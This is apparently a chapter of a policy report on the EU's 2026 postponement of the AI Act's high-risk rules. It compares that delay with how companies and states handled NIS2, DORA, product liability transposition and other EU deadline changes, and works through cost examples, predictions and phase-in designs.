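Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus in the final vote by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. There were far more abstentions than in March. The vote covered the whole package, including the ban on nudification apps and provisions on machinery, so the abstentions do not show how many members doubted the delay itself. The governments gave their final approval on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

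### Eight months with a deadline that would probably move

2 August 2026 remained the legal deadline until the new law entered into force. The table shows what a company could reasonably conclude at each stage.

| Date | Step | What a company could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes a conditional delay | The deadline may move, to an unknown date |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament and Council both want fixed dates | If it moves, it will probably move to December 2027 |
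| Late April | Negotiators fail to agree | The law may not pass in time |
| 7 May | Negotiators reach a deal | A delay is very likely |
| 29 June | Council gives final approval | Only signature and publication remain |
| 24 July | Official Journal publishes the law | The new dates are certain |
| 27 July | The law enters into force | The August deadline no longer applies |

The margin was small from the beginning. Early in 2026, the European Outdoor Group's *Projects & Resources*, a trade association's update for makers of outdoor gear, gave 1 August as the target for entry into force, one day before the deadline. Even after the deal in May, lawmakers could say only that they intended to adopt the text in time, according to *AI Act*, a Parliament press release reposted by PubAffairs Bruxelles. The European Commission, pleased with the pace, noted in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost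 innovation* (2026) that it had proposed the law "only five months ago". That is quick for an EU law, but those months were most of the time companies had left before the deadline.

In December 2025 the law firm William Fry told companies to keep working on high-risk compliance because nobody knew when the standards would be ready, or even whether the Omnibus would pass (*EU Digital Omnibus Proposal*, 2025). The firm sells this kind of advice, but a simple calculation supports it.

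Suppose the recruitment provider plans to launch a new product in September 2026. It can spend €50,000 now on tests and documents that it would have to redo once the standards appear. If it doesn't, and the August deadline stays, it will have to delay the launch by four months and lose €400,000 in profit. Stopping work makes sense only if the chance that the deadline stays is below one in nine. At exactly one in nine, the expected loss from stopping is about €44,000, the same as the expected waste from carrying on.

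Few people could have been that confident in December 2025, so the provider had good reason to continue through the winter. After the votes in March, and certainly after the deal in May, it had good reason to stop the work that depended on the standards. By then it might already have spent most of the €50,000. If the postponement had become law sooner, the provider would have avoided this expense, even with the same new deadline.

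As with backups under NIS2, the provider had little reason to stop work that would be useful under any standard, such as keeping records of training data or checking whether the software rejects qualified women more often than qualified men.

### Systems already on the market

The high-risk duties apply to a system that was on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The original Act included this rule, and the European Parliament and Council clarified it in the Omnibus. If a company lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit before the start date, later units of the same type and model also count as existing systems. The company can keep selling them without extra certification as long as the design stays the same.

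Suppose two companies sell similar recruitment software, and one launches in November 2027 and the other in January 2028. The second company must meet every high-risk requirement from launch, while the first can keep selling to new private customers for years without meeting any of them. This gives companies a strong reason to launch before 2 December 2027, even if their product would benefit from a few more months of testing.

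The postponement also widened the exemption for existing systems. Under the old dates, recruitment software launched between August 2026 and December 2027 would have had to comply immediately, but it now counts as an existing system and falls under the exemption.

The exemption covers "operators", a term that in the Act includes companies that use a system as well as those that sell it. An employer that buys the November 2027 software in 2029 would apparently have no high-risk duties either, and so would have a reason to prefer the older product. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whatever the launch date.

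A provider also has a reason not to change exempt software. Retraining it to correct a bias against older applicants, for example, might count as a significant change in design and trigger all the duties at once. In November 2025 the Commission said it was still preparing guidelines on "substantial modification", a related term in the Act. Until companies know which changes count as significant, some may put off improvements that would help the people the Act is meant to protect.

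The strength of these incentives depends on the product. A lift controller can be made to the same design for many years, so its exemption could last a long time. Recruitment software changes much faster, and a provider that froze its product in 2027 would soon lose customers to newer products. It is also unclear how the rule applies to software used over the internet, because the recital explaining it refers to "individual units", which suits lifts better than a service with weekly updates.

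### Did companies stop preparing?

Lawyers' advice to companies is much easier to find than evidence of what companies did. There seems to be no reliable count of how many paused, continued or cut their AI compliance work between November 2025 and July 2026.

The available evidence is indirect. When the law came out, Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, another law firm's alert, said many organisations would have to revisit their compliance plans. That assumes they had plans, but making a plan takes little work compared with carrying it out. The vendor claim that most enterprises were unprepared doesn't help, because it wouldn't distinguish a company that stopped work in November from one that had never started.

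One online compliance checker had heavy traffic in May 2026, the month of the deal, which suggests that people were still interested in the rules. However, some visitors may have been checking whether they could stop their compliance work, and others may have come because the transparency duties were still due to start that August.

Companies' past behaviour gives some reason to expect a pause. Most organisations in Belgium and Germany that registered under NIS2 did so in the last month before the deadline or later. A company that works this way would have had little work to pause in November 2025 and would instead have started later. Large providers are more likely to have continued, because their customers ask for proof of compliance and their products take longer to change. Both expectations are guesses, and a survey of the same companies' spending in autumn 2025 and again in summer 2026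 could easily prove them wrong.

### The case for the delay

The Commission blamed the delay on slow implementation by member states and companies' need for time to adapt, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). DIGITALEUROPE argued that compliance was not realistically possible while the necessary infrastructure was missing. This was nearly true for biometric systems. A provider of recruitment systems could have complied in August 2026, but at a higher cost and with less confidence that an authority would accept its work.

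Business groups disagreed about the form of the delay. Niestadt sets out their positions:

- CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, wanted the fixed dates that became law.
- SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the start linked to the standards and official guidance.
- Connect Europe and GSMA, two telecoms associations, wanted the rules to start a year after the standards were in place.

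A large company can write its own compliance methods if the standards are late, so it gains most from knowing the date. A firm with 30 employees depends on the standards, and a fixed date doesn't protect it if they are never published. The adopted law is therefore closer to the largest companies' request than to SME United's.

Small firms were also less united behind a delay than their associations. In the Commission's call for evidence, several business representatives asked for a new timetable, while SMEs asked for guidance, support tools and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law. The Commission's written panel for small firms drew only 106 responses, which is weak evidence of what millions of companies wanted. Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel argues that writing guidelines takes too long and favours established companies.

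The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did not carry out an impact assessment, so it did not compare the timetable with other options, such as a shorter delay or a year without fines. It expected a larger saving, about €223 million, from dropping the duty to train staff in AI, but lawmakers later kept a weaker version of that duty.

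Some supporters of the postponement had less to gain from it. Daniel Schnurr of CERRE, a research centre on regulation, found the longer timetable reasonable. The EU's data protection authorities supported the general aim of fixing the Act's practical problems but opposed several other changes.

### The case against it

Opponents of the delay argued that people would go unprotected for longer. The European consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about it, and the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl called it part of an unprecedented attack on digital rights. One critic told Euronews that a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge.

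A loan applicant already has some protection. Laws against discrimination apply to a bank whether or not it uses AI, and data protection law limits fully automated decisions. But a rejected applicant can rarely see how a model works, so she may never suspect that it treated her unfairly. The high-risk rules would help by requiring the provider to check its data for bias and keep records that an authority can inspect.

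How much protection people lost also depends on what would have happened if the rules had applied from August 2026. Without standards, many providers would have complied badly, and in some countries nobody could have checked. The loss is therefore probably smaller than sixteen months of full protection. It is still larger than zero, because the law would have led some companies to test their software more carefully.

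Companies that had prepared on time complain instead that they paid for work up to sixteen months before they needed it, while competitors that waited kept their money and can now use the finished standards. The Omnibus also changed some early starters' duties by moving machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules. The Commission will write similar requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. A maker of robot arms that had built its compliance programme around the AI Act will have to check it against the machinery law.

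The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component". For example, an AI system that only shortens waiting times for a lift does not count as one unless its failure could endanger someone. A company that prepared such a system as high-risk in 2025 may have done unnecessary work. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the law through Parliament, said in March 2026 that "Companies now need clarity on whether they are high risk or not". The new definition should help with that, though it most benefits companies that had not yet started preparing.

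The last objection is that one delay makes another more likely. The committees wanted support measures in place early enough "to avoid further application delays". The adopted law requires the Commission to ensure this but sets no consequence if it fails.

Some of the support is due very late even on schedule. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on combining the Act with product safety laws, a year before the rules for those products start. It has until 2 September 2027 to explain how providers should monitor high-risk systems after selling them. A provider of recruitment AI would then have three months to act on it. If the guidance or the standards are late again, companies can repeat the arguments that worked in 2026, but only a new law can move the dates.

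## What the cybersecurity record predicts for the AI Act's deadlines of 2027 and 2028

The AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to companies from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, even if national parliaments do nothing. Companies waiting for a NIS2 law had no such automatic dates, so their behaviour is an imperfect guide to what AI companies will do. EU cybersecurity rules that apply directly are a closer comparison. The best documented is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies since 17 January 2025.

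The EU adopted DORA and NIS2 on the same day, 14 December 2022. DORA gave financial companies two years to prepare and a fixed date for compliance, while food producers, which fall under NIS2, had to wait for their national parliaments to pass laws. DORA's first year was still messy, even with the preparation time and fixed date.

### DORA kept its date while the details came late

DORA leaves much of the detail to technical standards, which the three European Supervisory Authorities (for banking, insurance and securities markets) draft and the Commission adopts. Several of these standards came out after companies had to start complying with DORA.

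| Subject of the standard | Published | Compared with DORA's start date |
|---|---|---|
| Which incidents count as major | 25 June 2024 | Almost seven months before |
| Content and deadlines of incident reports | 20 February 2025 | Five weeks after |
| Penetration testing | 18 June 2025 | Five months after |
| Subcontracting of IT services | 2 July 2025 | Five and a half months after |

The first two dates come from the ESAs' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). The date for subcontracting comes from Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532 supplementing DORA* (2025), a post on a legal blog that also gives the date for the standard on penetration testing.

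The subcontracting standard was late because the Commission rejected the ESAs' draft. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission Rejects the RTS on Subcontracting Under DORA* (2025), the Commission objected that an article on chains of subcontractors went further than DORA allowed. A bank that had already revised its supplier contracts to match the draft may have negotiated for terms it did not need.

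The EU did not postpone DORA over any of this, so companies had to follow the act from January 2025 and add the details as they arrived. It did postpone deadlines for AI companies, partly because standards were late.

### What supervisors found

Under DORA, every financial company must keep a register of its contracts with IT suppliers and send it to its supervisor each year. The ESAs use the registers to find suppliers on which many financial companies depend, and have designated nineteen of them as critical.

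According to *DORA-update 7* (2026) from the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), only 40% of the registers from companies the AFM supervises passed the EU's checks in 2025, but 94% passed in 2026. The AFM credits experience and the outside help that many companies had hired. Its system also let companies correct and resubmit a register as often as necessary. The improvement shows that companies learned to fill in the register, which is easier than managing suppliers well.

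AFME's *DORA Register of Information* (2025), a position paper by a lobby group for banks and other financial firms, blames the authorities for much of the trouble in the first year. The European Central Bank provided a spreadsheet template, but national authorities required other file formats. Some authorities rejected files before they had finished checking them, so a company could fix one error and then learn of another. AFME has an interest in complaining, but the Dutch authority also acknowledges that companies were unsure about the format and how to complete the register.

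Even the deadlines still differed between countries in 2026. The Next Web (2026) gives 20 March for the Netherlands, 21 March for Malta and 30 March for Germany. Luxembourg's was 31 March, and CSSF's *DORA* (2026), a notice from its financial supervisor, reports that only 40% of companies had filed their registers fifteen days before the deadline. This was the second year of the exercise, and these companies were used to close supervision. However, the register describes contracts at the end of December, so companies had only three months to file it.

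When the AFM inspected companies in 2025, some lacked policies that DORA requires. Most could detect disruptions in time, but they often did too little to prevent them, especially in controlling access and fixing known flaws. Companies reported 65 major incidents, fewer than the AFM had expected.

Financial companies across the EU reported 3,383 major incidents for 2025. The ESAs left out about 15% of notified incidents because no final report had arrived by February 2026. Banks averaged 0.57 incidents each, compared with 0.18 for all financial companies. One likely reason is that banks already had procedures in place, having had to report major incidents under payments law since 2018. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, adds that cost figures were especially unreliable and that the ESAs plan to introduce automatic checks.

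DORA also raised a problem similar to the one that confused German companies under NIS2. It exempts small and medium-sized insurance intermediaries, but for a long time companies that sold insurance as a sideline did not know whether to count all their staff. The ESAs say they generally should, unless the insurance business is only of "limited significance", a phrase that will probably cause disputes too.

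The Luxembourg bankers' association, ABBL, reports improvements in documentation, contract management and IT governance. This is the industry's own account, but it is consistent with the Dutch figures. DORA seems to have made most companies act within about a year of its start date, though many were not ready on that date.

AI companies will probably do worse than financial companies, whose supervisors knew them and asked each for the same document every year. Nobody has announced a similar annual request for high-risk AI, and many states still have no AI authority.

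Directly binding rules also depend on national laws. DORA came with a companion directive, and in March 2025 the Commission opened infringement procedures against states that had not fully transposed it, according to Katten's *DORA Compliance*. A Bundestag committee approved Germany's bill to carry out the Cyber Resilience Act, a regulation on the security of digital products, on 14 October 2026 (Bundestag, *Ausschuss billigt Gesetzentwurf zu Cyberresilienz-Verordnung*, 2026). That was a month after manufacturers had to start reporting exploited flaws under the regulation's original timetable. Parliament was due to debate the German bill for the AI Act on 11 June 2026 (Hausding, *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026), ten months after the deadline for states to name their authorities.

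### Detailed rules for cloud providers, with or without a national law

On 17 October 2024, the day of the NIS2 deadline, the Commission adopted a regulation that sets detailed security requirements for cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces, companies that run other companies' IT systems, and several other digital businesses. It also defines what counts as a significant incident for each type of company, such as a complete outage of more than 30 minutes for a cloud provider.

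NIS2 places most of these companies under the jurisdiction of the state where they have their main EU establishment. A cloud provider based in Brussels had to report such an outage within 24 hours. The same definition was available to a competitor based in Dublin, but Ireland had no NIS2 law, so no authority could punish the competitor under NIS2 for not reporting. The competitor had only the lighter duties that Ireland had introduced under NIS1.

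The Dublin provider knew what the rules required but had no supervisor to enforce them. A seller of recruitment software could be in the same position in December 2027 if the standards are ready but its country's authority is not.

Some evidence suggests that detailed rules achieve little by themselves. The regulation requires companies that run other companies' IT systems to test their security and to have a procedure for installing updates. More than six months after it took effect, ENISA's 2025 survey found that many IT service providers still tested too little and fixed critical flaws slowly. Nobody measured the same companies before the regulation, so it may still have helped somewhat. But finished AI standards may also change less than the long wait for them suggests.

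### Where AI is different

A company that backs up its data protects itself first, while one that tests recruitment software for bias mainly protects job applicants, who neither choose the software nor pay for it. AI companies will therefore probably do less before they have to than the cybersecurity record suggests.

The provider gains something, since employers can face discrimination claims and may prefer software less likely to cause them. But applicants have few ways to get compensation from a provider. The EU dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to sue. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei of the European Parliament about the gaps this left and the case for new rules.

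AI systems also change faster than most security measures. A backup system installed in 2026 should still work in 2028, but a test report from 2026 may describe a model the provider has since replaced. Suppose a provider can test its recruitment software for €50,000 in January 2027, and there is a 60% chance that it will switch to a new model before December. Testing in January would waste €30,000 on average, because the provider would have to repeat the tests after a switch. The provider therefore has good reason to postpone the final tests, but not preparatory work it can reuse.

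Standards can go out of date too. Nannini and colleagues note that recent research on attacks against AI agents came too late to be included in the draft cybersecurity standard. They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts after release in ways nobody can trace. A company that sells such an agent may have to redesign it, which takes longer than writing the documents, so waiting for the final standard is risky.

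### Five predictions

The predictions in the table are about companies that sell the AI systems listed in Annex III, such as recruitment software. These companies must register most of the systems in a public EU database before selling them. The confidence levels are judgements, and three of the tests would require a new survey.

| Prediction | Confidence | Wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| Most providers that register by the deadline do so in the last two months | Fairly high | At least half of the systems in the database on 2 December 2027 were there by 2 October |
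| Large providers start preparing earlier than small ones | Fairly high | A survey by September 2027 finds small providers as likely to have started as large ones |
| Customers ask for proof before authorities do | High | A survey in December 2027 finds that fewer than a quarter of providers have had such a request |
| Supervision differs widely between states | Very high | At least 20 states have opened an investigation into a high-risk system by 2 December 2028 |
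| Expecting another postponement slows preparation | Low | A survey by September 2027 finds companies that expect a delay as well prepared as those that don't |

Many German and Belgian companies left registration under NIS2 until shortly before the deadline. The AI Act may instead produce a rush of product launches, because a provider that launches in November 2027 can use the exemption for existing systems to avoid registering. If many providers do this, the database will be nearly empty in December, and the number of launches that autumn will be a better measure of what companies did. Counting the providers that failed to register will also be hard, because nobody has a list of the systems that should be in the database.

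The cybersecurity record suggests that large companies will comply first, since small companies were much more likely to name budget as their main obstacle under NIS2. The order could be different for the AI Act because it regulates products. A firm with 30 employees that sells only recruitment software could lose its whole business if it doesn't comply, so it may start sooner than a large software group for which the same product is a sideline.

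Under NIS2, customers were already asking suppliers security questions before many countries had a national law. DORA also requires a bank's register to include an international identification code for each supplier, although many suppliers have no legal duty to hold one. AFME complains that getting the codes took long negotiations. Banks will probably send similar questions to companies that sell them credit-scoring AI before regulators do. But some customers may ask for nothing, because they can buy an older, exempt product.

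**Supervision will probably be uneven.** DORA's supervisors were experienced but still used different formats, deadlines and checks. AI authorities will start with less experience, and many states have been late in naming theirs. The best reason to doubt this prediction is that states have until December 2027 to catch up, and the AI Office, which supervises some AI systems itself, quickly started using its new powers. But national authorities will supervise most recruitment and credit-scoring systems, and twenty of them would have to act within a year to prove the prediction wrong.

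Some companies may put off compliance because they expect another delay. This prediction has the least support, since no survey seems to have asked companies whether they expect one. It is plausible because companies that had waited benefited from the last postponement. But a company may also wait because the standards are unfinished or its product is about to change, and outsiders cannot tell which reason applies.

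The Digital Omnibus took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force. At that speed, the Commission would have to propose another delay by late March 2027 to move the December 2027 deadline. The EU can act faster, as it did when it postponed its sustainability reporting rules. Still, if spring passes without a proposal and companies then begin to prepare in large numbers, many of them were probably waiting to see whether the date would move.

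### The Product Liability Directive as an early test

An earlier test of whether governments meet their deadlines comes on 9 December 2026, when they must have transposed the EU's new Product Liability Directive. The directive makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not at fault, and counts software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that go on sale after 8 December 2026. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to provide security updates while it still controls the product.

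The last full count, in Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), dates from August.

| Progress in August 2026 | States |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps only | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
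| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Counts differ somewhat, partly because a government can prepare a draft without publishing it. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists the same three laws but only eight published bills. In June 2026, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reported that about a third of states had published drafts. Governments also seem to leave much of the work until late.

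Germany has made progress since then. The Bundestag scheduled its vote on a bill to modernise product liability law for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed it that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026, press release). On 1 December, Nicolas (2026) reported in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new rules would cover apps and AI systems from 9 December.

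Austria is almost certain to be late. Its consultation on a draft law ended on 12 November, and the government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Spain had made no known progress by August and called an election for 29 November.

If the NIS2 pattern holds, more than half of the member states will miss the deadline for the product liability directive. The Commission sent its NIS2 letters six weeks after the NIS2 deadline, so a reasonable test of this prediction is whether it has sent letters over product liability to at least 14 of the 27 states by the end of March 2027. There is a good case for expecting fewer, because this directive requires no new supervisor and some states can transpose it by amending their civil code. If the three states with laws and the twelve with drafts all finish on time,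 at most twelve will be late.

A late law could affect customers immediately. Suppose a company launches a heating app in January 2027, and a faulty update shuts off the heating in two homes, one in Lithuania and one in Austria. The pipes freeze and burst, causing €3,000 of damage in each home. The Lithuanian owner can use the new rules, but the Austrian owner can't rely on an untransposed directive against a private company. Unless a later Austrian law covers the gap, she would have to use the old rules. She would then bear the first €500 herself and may have to argue that an app is a product. She might recover the difference from the Austrian state, because this directive, unlike NIS2, is clearly meant to give rights to individuals.

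The app's maker has less to gain from Austria's delay than a purely Austrian firm would. If it sells the same app in Germany or Lithuania, it already faces the new liability there and will probably not write a less careful update for Austria. Late transposition should therefore most affect preparation by firms that sell only in a single late state. Comparing how quickly these firms and similar German firms fix flaws would help test whether liability changes behaviour.

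National laws will still differ after every state has one. Most of the published bills let a manufacturer avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale, but Finland's does not. If an AI system fails in a way no test could have predicted, its maker might therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany.

The directive may push makers of lifts and medical software to prepare before August 2028, but it gives sellers of Annex III systems, such as credit-scoring and recruitment software, much less reason to start early. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money. A passenger injured by a faulty lift controller could therefore claim compensation, while a loan applicant rejected by a biased model generally could not.

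## Ways of phasing in duties that shorten the wait

Lawmakers can choose how much companies know while they wait for duties to start, and who bears the burden if preparations run late. But setting a start date does not make a standards committee finish sooner or a parliament vote earlier. Recent EU lawmaking provides seven designs to compare, one of which was proposed but never adopted.

### One date or several

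The simplest design applies every duty to every company on the same day. DORA did this for financial companies in January 2025. Because some of its technical standards came late, companies that had prepared early from drafts bore the cost. With a single date, companies also all need the same auditors and consultants in the same few months.

Staged duties spread the work out. Companies first do something cheap, such as registering, and later something expensive, such as proving that their security works. Each stage can give the authority what it needs for the next. In Italy, for example, ACN used the registrations to tell companies whether the law covered them. The main drawback is that the duty that protects people most comes last, so most of the harm from delay falls on the customers of newly covered companies, as it did in Italy.

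### Waiting for the standards

Lawmakers can also have duties start a set time after companies have the technical detail. The Commission proposed this for high-risk AI in 2025, with final dates on which the duties would start regardless, but Parliament and Council rejected it. The main weakness is that if the standards are very late, a final date shortens companies' notice when they need it most. Each month of delay also leaves job applicants and borrowers without the protection the duties would provide.

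The design also gives the people who write the standards some control over the date. Company experts sit on the committees, which decide by consensus, so a company that would rather not comply has a reason to keep objecting. Nobody has shown that companies did this with the AI standards, but a conditional start would have let them benefit from it. The EU's data protection authorities raised a related concern, warning against making the core high-risk requirements depend too heavily on when the standards were ready, according to *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys.

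"When the standards are ready" is also an uncertain date. Marcelin (2026) reports in *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, a note from the European Parliament's research service, that the standards bodies missed a second deadline, in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on how providers manage quality, and were still developing the rest.

Even the full set of standards may leave gaps. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue that general AI standards can prescribe methods and records but can't set thresholds that make sense in every sector. A miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be too high for medical diagnosis. They want additional standards for particular uses. Under a conditional start, the Commission would have had to decide how many of these standards were enough for the duties to begin.

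### Duties without fines, and exemptions for old products

A law can require companies to comply from the first day but delay the fines. Providers of general-purpose AI models had a year of duties without fines from August 2025. The main drawback is that harm done during that year may go unpunished, as might happen with the attack on Hugging Face. This hurts victims, as well as companies that complied at once while their competitors saved money by waiting.

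Exempting existing products is easier still for companies, because they can keep selling them. The AI Act does this for high-risk systems already on the market. Companies may respond as many medical device manufacturers did before new EU rules took effect. Those manufacturers renewed their certificates under the old rules, which gave them until May 2024 to comply, according to the consultancy NAMSA. Providers of recruitment software have a similar reason to launch before December 2027.

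The main problem with an exemption is that it favours old designs. Most of the harm falls on the people on whom the older products are used and on new competitors, which must comply from their first sale.

### Borrowed standards and late rescues

With recognised interim standards or codes, companies know what to do before the final text exists. Belgium did this for NIS2 by accepting ISO 27001 certificates. On a smaller scale, the European Parliament and Council used the Digital Omnibus to help machinery manufacturers. Until there are machinery standards for AI, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to be presumed to comply with the machinery rules.

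The code of practice for general-purpose models is a weaker kind of interim text, since following it brings no presumption of conformity. It may also last a long time, because by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for standards to replace it. An interim text fails when the final one differs or when another country won't accept it. Companies that followed it then have to pay for compliance a second time, though probably less than if they had started from nothing.

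The last design is largely unplanned. Lawmakers set a date, the preparations run late, and they postpone it shortly before it arrives, as they did with the high-risk rules in July 2026. Companies that prepared on time and the people the rules were meant to protect lose most. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* also warned that if the negotiations had run past August, authorities could have pursued companies for breaches that a later law might then have pardoned.

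The table shows what a company could know in time to prepare, judging by the main case for each design.

| Design and case | Covered? | What to do? | By when? | Who checks? | Who bears most of the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed date (DORA) | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Companies that prepared early |
| Staged duties (Italy) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Customers of newly covered companies |
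| Start tied to standards (2025 proposal) | Partly | If standards are on time | If standards are on time | In some states | People affected by AI decisions |
| Fines after duties (general-purpose models) | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Victims of early incidents |
| Exemption for existing products (AI Act) | Until the design changes | Partly | Depends on design changes | In some states | People affected by old products; new competitors |
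| Interim standards (Belgium) | No effect | Yes | No effect | No effect | Companies that must prove compliance again elsewhere |
| Last-minute postponement (AI Act) | Partly | No | No | In some states | Companies that prepared early; people the rules protect |

Staged duties and delayed fines come out best, but both were tried in favourable conditions. Italy had a capable central agency, and the AI Office supervises only a small number of model providers. Either design would have looked worse in a country with no authority, and some member states still have none for high-risk AI. The designs can also be combined, as in Belgium, which used staged duties and interim standards.

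### Three other postponements

The EU has also postponed rules on medical devices, sustainability reporting and deforestation. The three delays differ in how much they cost companies that had already prepared.

The EU's new rules for medical devices were due to apply in May 2020. The EU first postponed them by a year, then in 2023 let many older certificates remain valid until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. According to the Dutch health inspectorate's *Transitional periods for the MDR and IVDR*, the bodies that certify devices could not have finished in time, and many devices risked disappearing from the market without the extension.

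EUbusiness reported that the Commission wanted the 2023 extension to benefit only manufacturers that had already taken steps towards the new rules. To qualify, they had to apply for certification by 26 May 2024 and, according to Clinical Researcher (2023), could not significantly change a device's design or purpose. These conditions stopped companies from doing nothing, but those that already had a new certificate got no money back, and there is little evidence on how much they lost. QbD Group, a consultancy, thinks the extension gave manufacturers a false sense of security and caused further delays, but it sells help with applications and so has an interest in saying this.

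In April 2025 the EU gave most companies two more years before their first sustainability report. The largest listed companies had already started publishing reports for 2024, so they had paid for data systems and outside checks. In 2026 lawmakers limited the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. A listed company with 700 employees had therefore paid to meet a duty that no longer applied to it, while an unlisted company of the same size might have spent nothing. The listed company may still use its data to answer banks and investors, so the money was not necessarily all wasted.

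**Deforestation-free products.** The EU's deforestation regulation requires companies to show that products such as cocoa, coffee and palm oil do not come from recently deforested land. The EU has postponed it twice, from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025 and then to 30 December 2026, with another six months for small firms. Before the second delay, the Commission had proposed keeping the end-2025 date for larger companies but giving them a grace period. Parliament and Council replaced this with a full year's postponement, according to Linklaters' *EU changes to deforestation regulation reach the finish line*.

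In this case, Ferrero, Mars, Nestlé and others complained openly to the Commission in October 2025 that they had invested "in good faith that the European legislative framework and timeline were reliable" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2025)). In a letter that WWF (2025) published, environmental groups also said that another delay would reward laggards.

The changes to the law also made some preparation unnecessary. ESG Today's *EU Commission Says Simplification of EUDR Deforestation Law will Cut Costs* reports a Commission estimate that yearly compliance costs fell from €8.1 billion to €2.0 billion. Most of the saving came from simpler rules for very small and small operators, so the big food companies probably had less reason to regret preparing than one would expect from the total.

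Work on compliance continued, though. The European Forest Institute (EFI, 2026) reported that in several of eight case studies of producer countries, including coffee in Ethiopia and cocoa in Ghana, people in the industry kept working on technical preparations even where politicians were cautious. A July 2026 DairyReporter article, *Is environmental compliance becoming Big Food’s biggest cost?*, described food companies still investing in systems to trace their ingredients. These examples mostly involve large buyers and organised export industries, and smaller firms may have behaved differently.

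Repeated delays to the EU deforestation rules also made Australian exporters doubt that the rules would really start. Condon (2026), in *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone*, described a webinar in late September, three months before the start date, that seemed to have removed those doubts.

### A known date or a guaranteed year

Companies often ask for both a fixed date and finished standards, but sometimes they can have only one. To compare the two, suppose a provider of recruitment software has two years before the high-risk rules are due to apply. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate that complying costs between €23,850 and €40,400 per system. The estimate is second-hand, but the comparison doesn't depend on the exact amount, so this example uses €40,000.

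Half of the €40,000 pays for general work, such as keeping records of training data. The other half pays for tests and documents that depend on the standards and take a year to complete. If the provider does this second part before the standards appear, it has a 50% chance of having to repeat the work. The standards are equally likely to appear in month 6, 12, 18 or 30.

If the date is known, the duties start in month 24 whatever happens, and the provider can wait until month 12 at the latest to begin the tests and documents. If the date is unknown, the duties start 12 months after the standards appear, much as two telecoms associations wanted, so the provider never has to begin this work before the standards are available.

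| Standards appear | Known date: expected cost | Known date: duties start | Unknown date: cost | Unknown date: duties start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | €40,000 | Month 24 | €40,000 | Month 18 |
| Month 12 | €40,000 | Month 24 | €40,000 | Month 24 |
| Month 18 | €50,000 | Month 24 | €40,000 | Month 30 |
| Month 30 | €50,000 | Month 24 | €40,000 | Month 42 |
| Average | €45,000 | Month 24 | €40,000 | Month 28.5 |

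The unknown date saves the provider €5,000 on average, but the duties start four and a half months later on average, and a year and a half later in the worst case. The provider would wait an average of 16.5 months for the standards. If not knowing the date costs it more than about €300 a month over that time, for instance to keep a consultant available, the known date is cheaper.

A known date also requires the provider to do the general work before month 24. Without one, the provider can leave everything until the standards appear, which might mean doing nothing for two and a half years.

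Stokey (2016), *Wait-and-see*, reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model of a firm that expects a single tax change but does not know the new rate. If the date is known and far off, the firm keeps investing for a while before it pauses, and the pause is short if the possible rates are close together. If the date is random, the firm also holds back, unless the change is unlikely to come soon. In both versions, investment jumps once the firm knows the rate. If AI providers behave similarly, many will want the same testers and assessors just after the standards come out. But the model concerns taxes on capital, and a compliance programme is a much smaller decision.

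If reliable drafts cut the chance of having to repeat the work from 50% to 10%, the provider's average cost under the known date would fall to €41,000, only €1,000 more than under the unknown date. A small provider without an expert on the committee therefore has a practical interest in how openly the committee works. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

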